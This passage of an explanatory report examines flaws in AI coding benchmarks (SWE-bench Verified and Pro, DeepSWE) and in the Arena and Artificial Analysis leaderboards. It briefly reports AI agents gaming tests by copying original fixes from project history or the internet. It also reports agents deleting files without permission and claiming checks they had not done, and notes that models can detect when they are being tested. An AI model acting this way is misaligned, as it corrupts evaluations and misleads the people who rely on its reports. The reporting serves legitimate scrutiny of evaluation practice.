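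OpenAI then looked for memorisation more widely. It used GPT-5 to test three models on every task in Verified: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task, the original fix and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised. A second model graded the answers, and for the worst cases another check confirmed that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions. Gemini reproduced a Django task and its fix, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, so the size of the leak is unknown.

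### Scale AI's replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI, the data company that co-organised Humanity's Last Exam, had released Pro five months earlier. Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presented the benchmark as the successor to Verified, with harder tasks and code that models had not seen.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) called resolving GitHub issues a "de-facto standard" for judging coding agents and set out to repair it. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held out, and 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups. The public code carries licences such as the GPL, which restrict how companies can reuse it. The researchers expected this to keep the code out of commercial training data, though a licence does not physically prevent copying.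 To avoid unfair tests, people listed each task's requirements and named the functions the tests would look for. The tasks are also larger, with original fixes averaging 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the tasks in Verified needed only one or two lines.

According to Scale Labs' results page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 solved only 23.3% of Pro's public tasks, while most top models scored over 70% on Verified. But Deng and colleagues reported 41.8% for GPT-5 in a separate run on the same 731 tasks with the same scaffold. OpenAI later wrote that the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points. Measured from 41.8%, the gain is 38.5 points.

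OpenAI ran its memory check on Pro before recommending it, and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the day after OpenAI's announcement, reported faulty tests in an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task requires the model to let people join a forum with an invitation and no email address, but the tests supply an email address every time. In another, the tests preserve an old bug in which "is not one of" behaves like "is one of", so a correct patch fails. The author begged developers not to switch to Pro.

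Developers switched to SWE-Bench Pro anyway. The Center for AI Safety put it on its public dashboard, and the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* records that staff had to fix faults in the software that runs the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a Pro score with a footnote about evidence of memorisation. As Ganhotra points out, Anthropic included a similar footnote when it launched Claude Opus 4.7, and both companies kept the scores in their announcements.

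### DeepSWE and the reordered index

In May 2026 a startup called Datacurve released a rival test, DeepSWE, with 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, so there is no published fix that a model could have memorized. According to Epoch AI, each task has a hand-written grader that checks what the finished program does, regardless of how the programmer named its parts. The solutions are about five and a half times as long as SWE-bench Pro's, and the instructions are less than half as long.

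Datacurve also checked how accurately Pro's tests graded patches, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. It drew 30 tasks at random from each of Pro and DeepSWE, ran ten models on them three times, and asked a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. The sample was small, the judge could be wrong, and Datacurve was promoting its own product, although it published its data and a record of every run.

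The same audit found that each Pro task came with the project's full history of changes, including the original fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix and copied it in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed. Copied fixes accounted for about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied the fix. But in July, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a sister test built on Pro's projects, needed changes because OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as well as Anthropic's Fable 5, had started looking up published fixes, sometimes over the internet.

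Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched a Coding Agent Index in May 2026 with a hard subset of Pro as one of its three parts. A coding agent here is a model plus the program that lets it work on code, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. In mid-June the company replaced the Pro subset with DeepSWE because some models had been copying fixes from the project history. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the company made the same change in its broader Intelligence Index.

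The order of the agents changed because Artificial Analysis had changed the test, not because any agent had improved. Codex with GPT-5.5 went from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77. Codex had scored 31 on the Pro subset, compared with between 64 and 84 on the other tests. If the three parts had equal weight, as they do in the current index, Codex's 11-point rise means that its score on the part that changed rose by about 33 points, from 31 to roughly 64. A buyer choosing between Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 would have seen a different product ahead in late June than in early June.

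DeepSWE also has limits. It made every model edit files through plain shell commands, although developers train their models on particular editing tools, and it included no tasks in C++ or Java. Its ranking is therefore not necessarily the correct one where it differs from Pro's.

### The audit of Pro

OpenAI's own audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' past attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents built on Codex examined each task several times and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five experienced engineers assessed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews agreed in 74%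 of cases. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Scale AI's written requirements were supposed to prevent many of the faults. In a task from the OpenLibrary project, the instructions specified one space, but the hidden test required two. The engineers identified tests that checked too little as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI agents' review.

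| | Verified | Pro: agent-assisted review | Pro: engineers' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed by hand or by agents | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks judged flawed | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Highest score without passing a flawed task | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% | 80.3% |

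The best score on Pro, 80.3%, was well above what a model could get from the sound tasks alone. It represents 587 solved tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 sound. At least 105 of the passes must therefore have been on tasks they considered broken, or at least 56 by the agents' count. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, but they were the main problem in only about 69 tasks. By the engineers' figures, then, the best model passed at least 36 tasks whose instructions or tests were unfair in some other way. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the fix or looked it up.

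The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, so the audit may have missed broken tasks among the other 445. The engineers may also have found fault too readily if they knew that every task was under suspicion. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they did this. Still, even half the error rate that OpenAI estimated would be much larger than the gaps between leading models' scores.

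OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and this time named no replacement. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing AI.

### Whether OpenAI retired the tests to suit itself

OpenAI competes on these tests, and it has now told the industry to abandon two of them. When OpenAI rejected Verified, The Decoder suggested a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, particularly those with open-weight models. The Pro case adds some support to that suspicion. OpenAI's Codex had done badly on the Pro subset and gained 11 points when Artificial Analysis dropped the subset from its index. OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro a month later.

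But the evidence of faults does not depend on OpenAI's good faith. The pylint and sympy tasks are public, so anyone can compare the issue with the tests. Datacurve, Artificial Analysis and the LessWrong author had all reported serious problems with Pro before OpenAI did. Another LessWrong user audited the whole set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass. OpenAI had helped to create Verified, and some of the most damaging evidence concerned its own GPT-5.2. OpenAI didn't question any open-weight models, so it offered no evidence that they had memorised more than others.

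The suspicion is more reasonable about timing and disclosure. OpenAI warned about contamination in August 2024 but took a year and a half to act. It recommended Pro to the whole industry without auditing its tests as it had just audited Verified's, and left the recommendation in place for five months after an outsider published examples of the problems. In 2024 OpenAI released its developers' ratings of every task they had checked, but in 2026, as Ganhotra points out, it published its findings without the verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could rescore the leading models on the sound tasks alone and see which companies had benefited from the broken ones. Ganhotra proposes making such disclosure a condition for publishing any leaderboard.

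Others kept using the tests after OpenAI's withdrawal. A US government agency continued to compare Chinese and American models on Verified. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August paper introducing an AI model for scientific work, reported a score on Pro. The model's developers had first altered the test environment to stop agents reading the fix in the project history. Companies are also publishing more results that outsiders can't check. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, but it gave no results for competitors and didn't describe the test's contents.

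DeepSWE lasted four months in the Coding Agent Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the company replaced it in October 2026 with FrontierCode, which grades a patch by whether a project's maintainers would accept it, and moved to a harder version of FrontierCode in November. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, introduced that version in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The new version's tasks are secret, so outsiders can't audit them as they audited Pro's.

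## Arena: ranking models by users' votes

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. Visitors ask two unnamed models any question they like and vote for the better answer. The site therefore has no fixed set of questions that could leak in advance and no answer key that could contain mistakes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was renamed LMArena in 2025 and Arena in January 2026.

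Arena's founders noticed that early chatbots' benchmark scores did not match how well they conversed, according to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), a summary of an interview with the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. The founders got their first votes by handing out Amazon gift cards on campus, and at one point the site had only about 30 users a day. The South African news site TechCentral (2026) reported that by the first week of July 2026, Arena's text leaderboard had 7.15 million votes on 369 models. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) calls Arena the de facto scorecard for leading models and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their ranks at launches. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image-generating AI,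 describes voting leaderboards as having the same status in that field.

### From votes to a score

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's voters, describes how voting works. The visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models chosen by the site, side by side and labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like, then votes for one answer, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't sway it.

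A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and video games. It gives each AI model i a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer then finds the strengths that best explain all the votes. Suppose model A wins two-thirds of its votes against B, and B wins two-thirds of its votes against C. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results. They imply that A would win four-fifths of its votes against C, even if no user has compared the two.

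Arena converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If R is the published score, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard with 1,509 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model from any other company, had 1,486. A 23-point lead means voters would prefer Fable 5 about 53% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−23/400)) = 0.533), counting a tie as half a win for each model. It would take about 900 direct votes between the two to distinguish that lead from no lead at the 95% level. The top ten models were all within roughly 30 points, as TechCentral pointed out, so the first would beat the tenth in only about 54% of votes. Fable 5 and Gemini differed much more in price than in score, with Gemini costing businesses about a fifth to a quarter as much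 per word.

### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, reached second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered an experimental version customised to appeal to voters and released a different one to the public. Surge AI, a company that supplies human feedback to AI developers, says the experimental version answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not give the time.

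Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. Maverick's second place had not shown how well the model that people could download would perform. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could see what voters had seen. It also added the public version to the site and promised to change its rules.

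### Publishing the best of 27

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) revealed that Meta had tested many other versions on Arena without publishing their scores. The researchers analysed two million Arena contests, or "battles", covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them worked for Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they had started looking into Arena because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

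"The Leaderboard Illusion" looked for unreleased models in about 5,800 battles collected from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. A developer could see each version's score, release the version it preferred and leave the others' scores unpublished.

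Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true strength, and chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of σ. Each version has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2σ above its true strength. The chance that none does is 0.977²⁷, or 53%, so the highest score is more than 2σ too high almost half the time. On average, it is 2.0σ too high. The average excess is 0.56σ for two versions, 1.54σ for ten and 2.25σ for 50, so each extra version adds less than the one before.

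The standard error of a model's score, σ, depends on the number of votes. Arena used to list a model once it had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of private testing. With that many votes, σ is about 8 points for a model that wins about half its battles. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would then gain about 16 points by chance, which is two-thirds of Fable 5's lead over Gemini in 2026.

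Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer with several entries can benefit from noise by keeping only the one that scores highest.

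The researchers' simulation is less convincing. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation only drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. Arena ran its own simulation from real votes and found a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives about 14 points in that case, so Arena was much closer on the size of the effect.

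Arena also argued that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in after a model's release. If a model gained 16 points by luck in its first 2,000 votes, the gain falls to about 8 after another 2,000, but by then the company has already announced its rank. Arena's other defence was that versions often differ in quality, and one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find the best one. This is reasonable as long as voters reward what users need, but if they reward emojis, private testing helps developers choose versions for their emojis.

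Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the unpublished scores, which would have shown outsiders how well companies were doing at building useful models. The scores would also show how much Meta gained by testing 27 versions, because Singh and colleagues could not see how voters had rated them.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Every battle also gives developers an example of what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The shares were uneven partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a small startup, ever exceeded 3.3%. Private testing added to the imbalance. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with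 one private version on the site and 19.4% with three.

Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also rejected a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The lower figure excluded models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose makers do not publish everything needed to rebuild them. With those models included, the researchers' own estimates add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

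To test whether Arena data helps a model climb the leaderboard, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while scores on MMLU, the knowledge exam, fell slightly.

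Arena objected that the experiment did not prove any gain on the live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters. But according to Singh and colleagues, ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. The slight fall on MMLU is weak evidence that the model had learned only to please Arena's voters, because a multiple-choice exam would not measure a real improvement in conversation either.

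Arena itself has since provided stronger evidence that access to its data gives a model an advantage on its leaderboards. In October 2026 it announced that it had trained an image model, FLUX.2-dev, with the help of five million of its users' votes, and that the model had risen to second place on its live image leaderboard. Some of the training signal came from written criteria, so the votes may not account for all of the improvement.

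Retiring models can also skew Arena's rankings, because a retired model keeps a score based on older prompts and cannot benefit if newer ones suit it better. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every battle tests the same ability, but the prompts on Arena change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired.

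The researchers simulated this with four models and two types of task. Model A beat model B in 90% of battles on the first type but only 20% on the second. When the researchers retired B halfway through, just as the tasks were shifting towards the second type, the final ranking of all four models changed. Arena says it reweights votes so that the frequency of battles does not bias the scores, but reweighting can't supply results for battles that never took place.

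### The rules since Llama 4

Arena denied having a secret policy. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. In early 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI, although Cohere had entered at least four of them for the study. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* did allow anonymous tests, but Arena promised to "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear.

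By September 2025 LMArena (2025) had put the permission in writing and started a public list of retired models. It also marked the score of any model first tested in private as preliminary until the model had collected enough new votes after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the rules, directly addresses the Maverick problem. A developer can have a score published shortly before a model's release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. The April rules also made a public model's chance of appearing in a battle "typically uniform", with exceptions, whereas the September rules had favoured high-scoring models.

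Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private result and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena has done neither, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions, see the results in private and withdraw any they like. The practice is common among the largest companies. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site under the codename "summit" before releasing it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

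### Fake votes and stylish answers

Blind voting prevents casual favouritism, but a dishonest voter may be able to recognise a model by its style or by asking who made it. If a model has won exactly half of its 10,000 votes, about 700 extra wins would raise its win rate to 53.3%, which is worth 23 points against opponents of equal strength. Finding the model is the hard part, because if it appears in 2% of battles, a cheat would have to start about 35,000 conversations to meet it 700 times. A program could do this much more easily than a person.

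Arena's developers expected that fierce competition would lead people to try to manipulate the results, according to ZDNet Korea. Angelopoulos has said that Arena does not pay voters because payment would attract the wrong behaviour, but this policy does not deter someone who stands to gain from a model's rank.

Honest voters can also choose the wrong answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' own paper, analysed the site when it had about 240,000 votes and found that the votes agreed well with expert ratings. Surge AI later reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters favour answers that look competent over correct ones, and cites, among other examples, a winning answer that invented a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge competes with Arena for AI companies' money, and reasonable people may differ over many pairs of answers,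 but checking an answer does take far longer than noticing that it is well laid out.

Arena introduced a setting called style control, which is meant to remove the effect of style and formatting from the ranking. In July 2026 it added a more direct check, which measures factual accuracy. For about 130,000 text battles, Arena used software to extract the factual claims in each answer and AI search agents to estimate the probability that each claim was true. The model with the higher average wins the battle on facts. The new ranking combines these results, weighted at 25%, with the human votes. Factual accuracy alone would not make a good ranking, because a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims.

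Preference and accuracy were only weakly related. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points when accuracy counted for more. OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. The average answer contained five claims, and 87% of all claims were true. If errors were spread evenly, about half of the answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. The AI agents that checked the claims can make mistakes, but these results, which come from Arena itself, are strong evidence that its main ranking is a poor guide to accuracy.

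The main ranking is still the default. To see the factuality ranking, visitors have to open the filters, click on corrections and select factuality, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

### Competing for attention

For *Gaming the Arena*, Hind (2025), a researcher at the University of Manchester, closely studied how the platform works. Hind argues that AI companies care so much about these votes because they need attention, both inside and outside the field, to expand and sell their products, and staged "battles" between models provide it. Hind calls the spread of this format "arena-ization" and developers' efforts to win attention through it "arena gaming".

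At a Google event in May 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro was first in every LMArena category. According to ZDNet Korea's summary of Hind's paper, Hind compares the votes to newspaper circulation and television ratings, which also measure attention. Hind worries that developers will concentrate on narrowly beating the leader instead of making useful models, and that small changes in rank will look like meaningful progress. The ranking also reduces a model's value to one number that does not depend on what people use the model for.

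On November 14, 2024, a Google model took first place. An OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues thought such quick changes implausible unless the companies were testing several versions at once. Such short leads are of little help to a customer choosing a model, but companies can still announce them to the press.

Attention can't be the developers' only motive, though, because they also pay Arena for detailed results that the public doesn't see.

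### From research project to company

Arena became a company in April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 dispute. In May it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform* (2025). In September it started selling its first product, AI Evaluations, an analysis of how users rate a model in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions.

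LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and said that they use its evaluations to improve their models. Its annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 million by December 2025 and reached $100 million by June 2026. The Next Web pointed out that this income is less secure than subscriptions would be, because customers pay for what they use. In October 2026 investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

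Arena now earns money from companies whose products it ranks. Credit rating agencies do the same, and governments regulate them partly for that reason. In TechCrunch's podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, Arena's founders discussed what they call "structural neutrality". According to TBPN Digest, Angelopoulos mainly argues that Arena's value depends entirely on its independence, so selling first place would destroy the business, even for hundreds of millions of dollars. Arena also calculates its scores from the public's votes, using software it has published.

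This is a good argument that Arena would not sell ranks, because a sold rank would be valuable only while people trusted the leaderboard, and a leak would end that trust. The argument is weaker for decisions that are easier to defend, such as how many private tests to allow, which models to retire, or whether accuracy should count in the default ranking. Arena could favour its customers in any of these without altering a vote. Outsiders can rerun the published software, but Arena releases only a fraction of its data.

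Arena also has a conflict of interest even if it treats every paying customer equally. It sells developers information about what its users like, and the same users' votes determine the developers' ranks. A company that pays for this analysis and uses it well should rise on the leaderboard. Its gains may reflect a better product, but a rival that cannot afford the service is at a disadvantage. The users whose votes make the service possible are unpaid. According to Arena, they had contributed more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards by June 2026.

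### Ranking the conduct of agents

In June 2026 Arena also opened a leaderboard that ranks how models behave as AI agents, which write code, search the web and create documents for users. Arena reports that users gave the agents 160,480 tasks in one week, and that writing code was the largest category at 17.5%.

On 8 October, the day it announced its latest funding, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which measures whether agents do what users ask and report honestly on what they did. The index covers 27 models in 90,000 sessions with real users. It penalises agents for taking unauthorised actions, attributing information to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished work they have not done. Arena reported that newer generations of models did better, but that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not. OpenAI's GPT-6.1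 Sol was among the highest scorers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth in the preliminary ranking.

Arena argues for using real sessions on the grounds that a fixed test stops working once a model can detect that it is being tested, according to the funding announcement reported in ITHome's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*. Arena also said in the announcement that the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use, and that it was taking on this role, although it would be judging models made by its own customers.

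Scoring a model's conduct is also harder than counting votes. Another of Arena's agent measures, steerability, used to be based only on how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would have scored 80%, while one that made a single mistake and didn't fix it would have scored zero. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says the company changed the calculation on 30 September because the best new models needed fewer corrections and were getting no credit for it.

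## The Artificial Analysis index: many tests in one number

A composite index combines the results of several tests into one score. Its makers choose the tests, convert the results to a common scale and decide how much each test counts. A closely watched example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, the company whose ranking of coding agents changed order in June 2026 when it replaced one test with another. The company published six versions of the index between January and October 2026, and some models' ranks changed from one version to the next.

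### How nine tests become one score

The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four areas, and Artificial Analysis gives each area 25% of the weight.

| Area | Test | Tasks | Weight | Private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects lasting several weeks) | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA (routine work across business apps) | 657 | 5% | Yes |
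| | GDP.pdf (questions about long professional documents) | 100 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work through typed computer commands) | 66 | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research done the same way) | 70 | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual recall and avoiding invented answers) | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
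| | HLE-Diamond (a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam) | 1,000 | 10% | No |

The choice of tests affects what companies can advertise. VentureBeat reported that version 4, released in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which AI companies had long cited in their marketing. Developers had highlighted AIME 2025 more often than any other test the year before.

Most of the nine tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces a rating on a chess-like scale similar to Arena's. Artificial Analysis converts it with the formula

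component score = (rating − 500) / 2000

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. In October the leader on this test, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a rating of 1,812. That converts to 0.656 and, at a weight of 15%, contributes 9.8 points to the index. A 100-point lead in the rating is worth 0.75 index points. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points, so AA-Briefcase would separate models twice as much at the same official weight.

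Grading also affects the result. Artificial Analysis uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge the work in AA-Briefcase, and the index ranks all three companies' products. Using judges from all three is meant to reduce favouritism towards any one family of models. When Artificial Analysis upgraded its grading models in August 2026, scores rose slightly, although it said the rankings stayed largely the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

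### How weights change a ranking

Suppose two models take three tests, including an exam and a coding test, and an index maker considers two sets of weights. In the first, the exam counts for 50% and the other two tests for 25% each. In the second, the coding test counts for 50%.

| | Exam | Coding | Office work | Index, exam at 50% | Index, coding at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 67.5 | 57.5 |
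| Model B | 60 | 70 | 60 | 62.5 | 65.0 |

Model A leads by 5 points with the first set and trails by 7.5 with the second, though neither model has changed. A is 30 points better on the exam and 20 points worse on each of the other tests. If w is the exam's share of the weight, A's lead is

30w − 20(1 − w) = 50w − 20

so A comes first whenever the exam counts for more than 40%. No weights could put A behind if it had won all three tests. When each model wins at least one, the index maker can put either of them first.

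The right weights depend on the work a buyer needs done, so Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for professions. In its finance and accounting index, the company gives AA-Briefcase a weight of 30%, twice the test's share of the main index. The company concedes that the main index may not suit every use, but calls it more useful than any other metric for comparing language models.

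### Three sets of scores in a week

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the index was at version 4.1.1, which gave Astra 61 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 66. Four days later, version 4.2 gave them 55 and 57, and three days after that, version 4.3 gave both 53, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber.

Version 4.2, published on 4 September, added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, the science exam, because it was saturated. It also raised the weight on tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it wanted more realistic tasks and fewer opportunities for developers to game the tests. It had held back updates to keep the index stable during recent launches, but decided AI was now moving too quickly to wait for version 5.

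Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which raised the private share to 45%. Artificial Analysis kept the weights of the replaced tests, 10% and 5%. If nothing else changed, Fable's four-point drop in the index means it scored about 27 points lower on the two new tests than on the old pair (4 ÷ 0.15), and Astra's two-point drop means it scored about 13 points lower. Rounding could move either figure by several points, but Astra clearly lost less when the tests became harder.

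The stated reasons are good, and the new tests don't look hand-picked to help OpenAI. Fable led Astra on AA-Briefcase, the most heavily weighted of the new tests. Astra led by about seven percentage points on both GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gained it 0.7 index points on each. Still, Artificial Analysis set the new weights after Astra's launch, when it already had scores for both models. Publishing both versions of the index side by side for a month would have made the effect of its choices easier to see.

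On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Astra had tied for first place, without mentioning that it had been five points behind the week before. It also reported that the tied models differed in cost, with Astra averaging $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63.

### Version 5 and the open-weight gap

Version 5 followed on 27 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. The four coding and science tests make up half the index but have only 308 tasks in total. That alone gives a leading model's score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

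The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46 points, but nobody could download it yet. The best models whose weights were already available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32 points, 26 behind the leader.

The release of stronger proprietary models doesn't explain the change. GLM-5.3 scored at least 42 in version 4.3, at most 11 points behind Astra's 53. In version 5, it was 25 points behind the same model.

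One possible explanation is that the older, more public tests overstated the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers had trained the models for those tests. If public tests did overstate their abilities, the gap should be widest on the private tests. Another possible explanation is that the new mix of tests gives more weight to work that these models do badly.

The gap between Kimi and Opus 5.5 is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both of which are public. Kimi scored 37% on the first, against 68% for Opus 5.5, and 34% on the second, against 59%. Multiplied by the tests' weights, these differences come to 3.1 and 3.8 points, more than half of the 12-point gap. FrontierCode adds another 3.1 points and CritPt 1.6. The differences on the other five tests almost cancel out, partly because Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%.

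The private share rose by 15 percentage points in version 5, entirely because of FrontierCode. The other four private tests already counted as private in version 4.3. Newly private questions can therefore account for only about 3 of the 9 points by which the gap grew.

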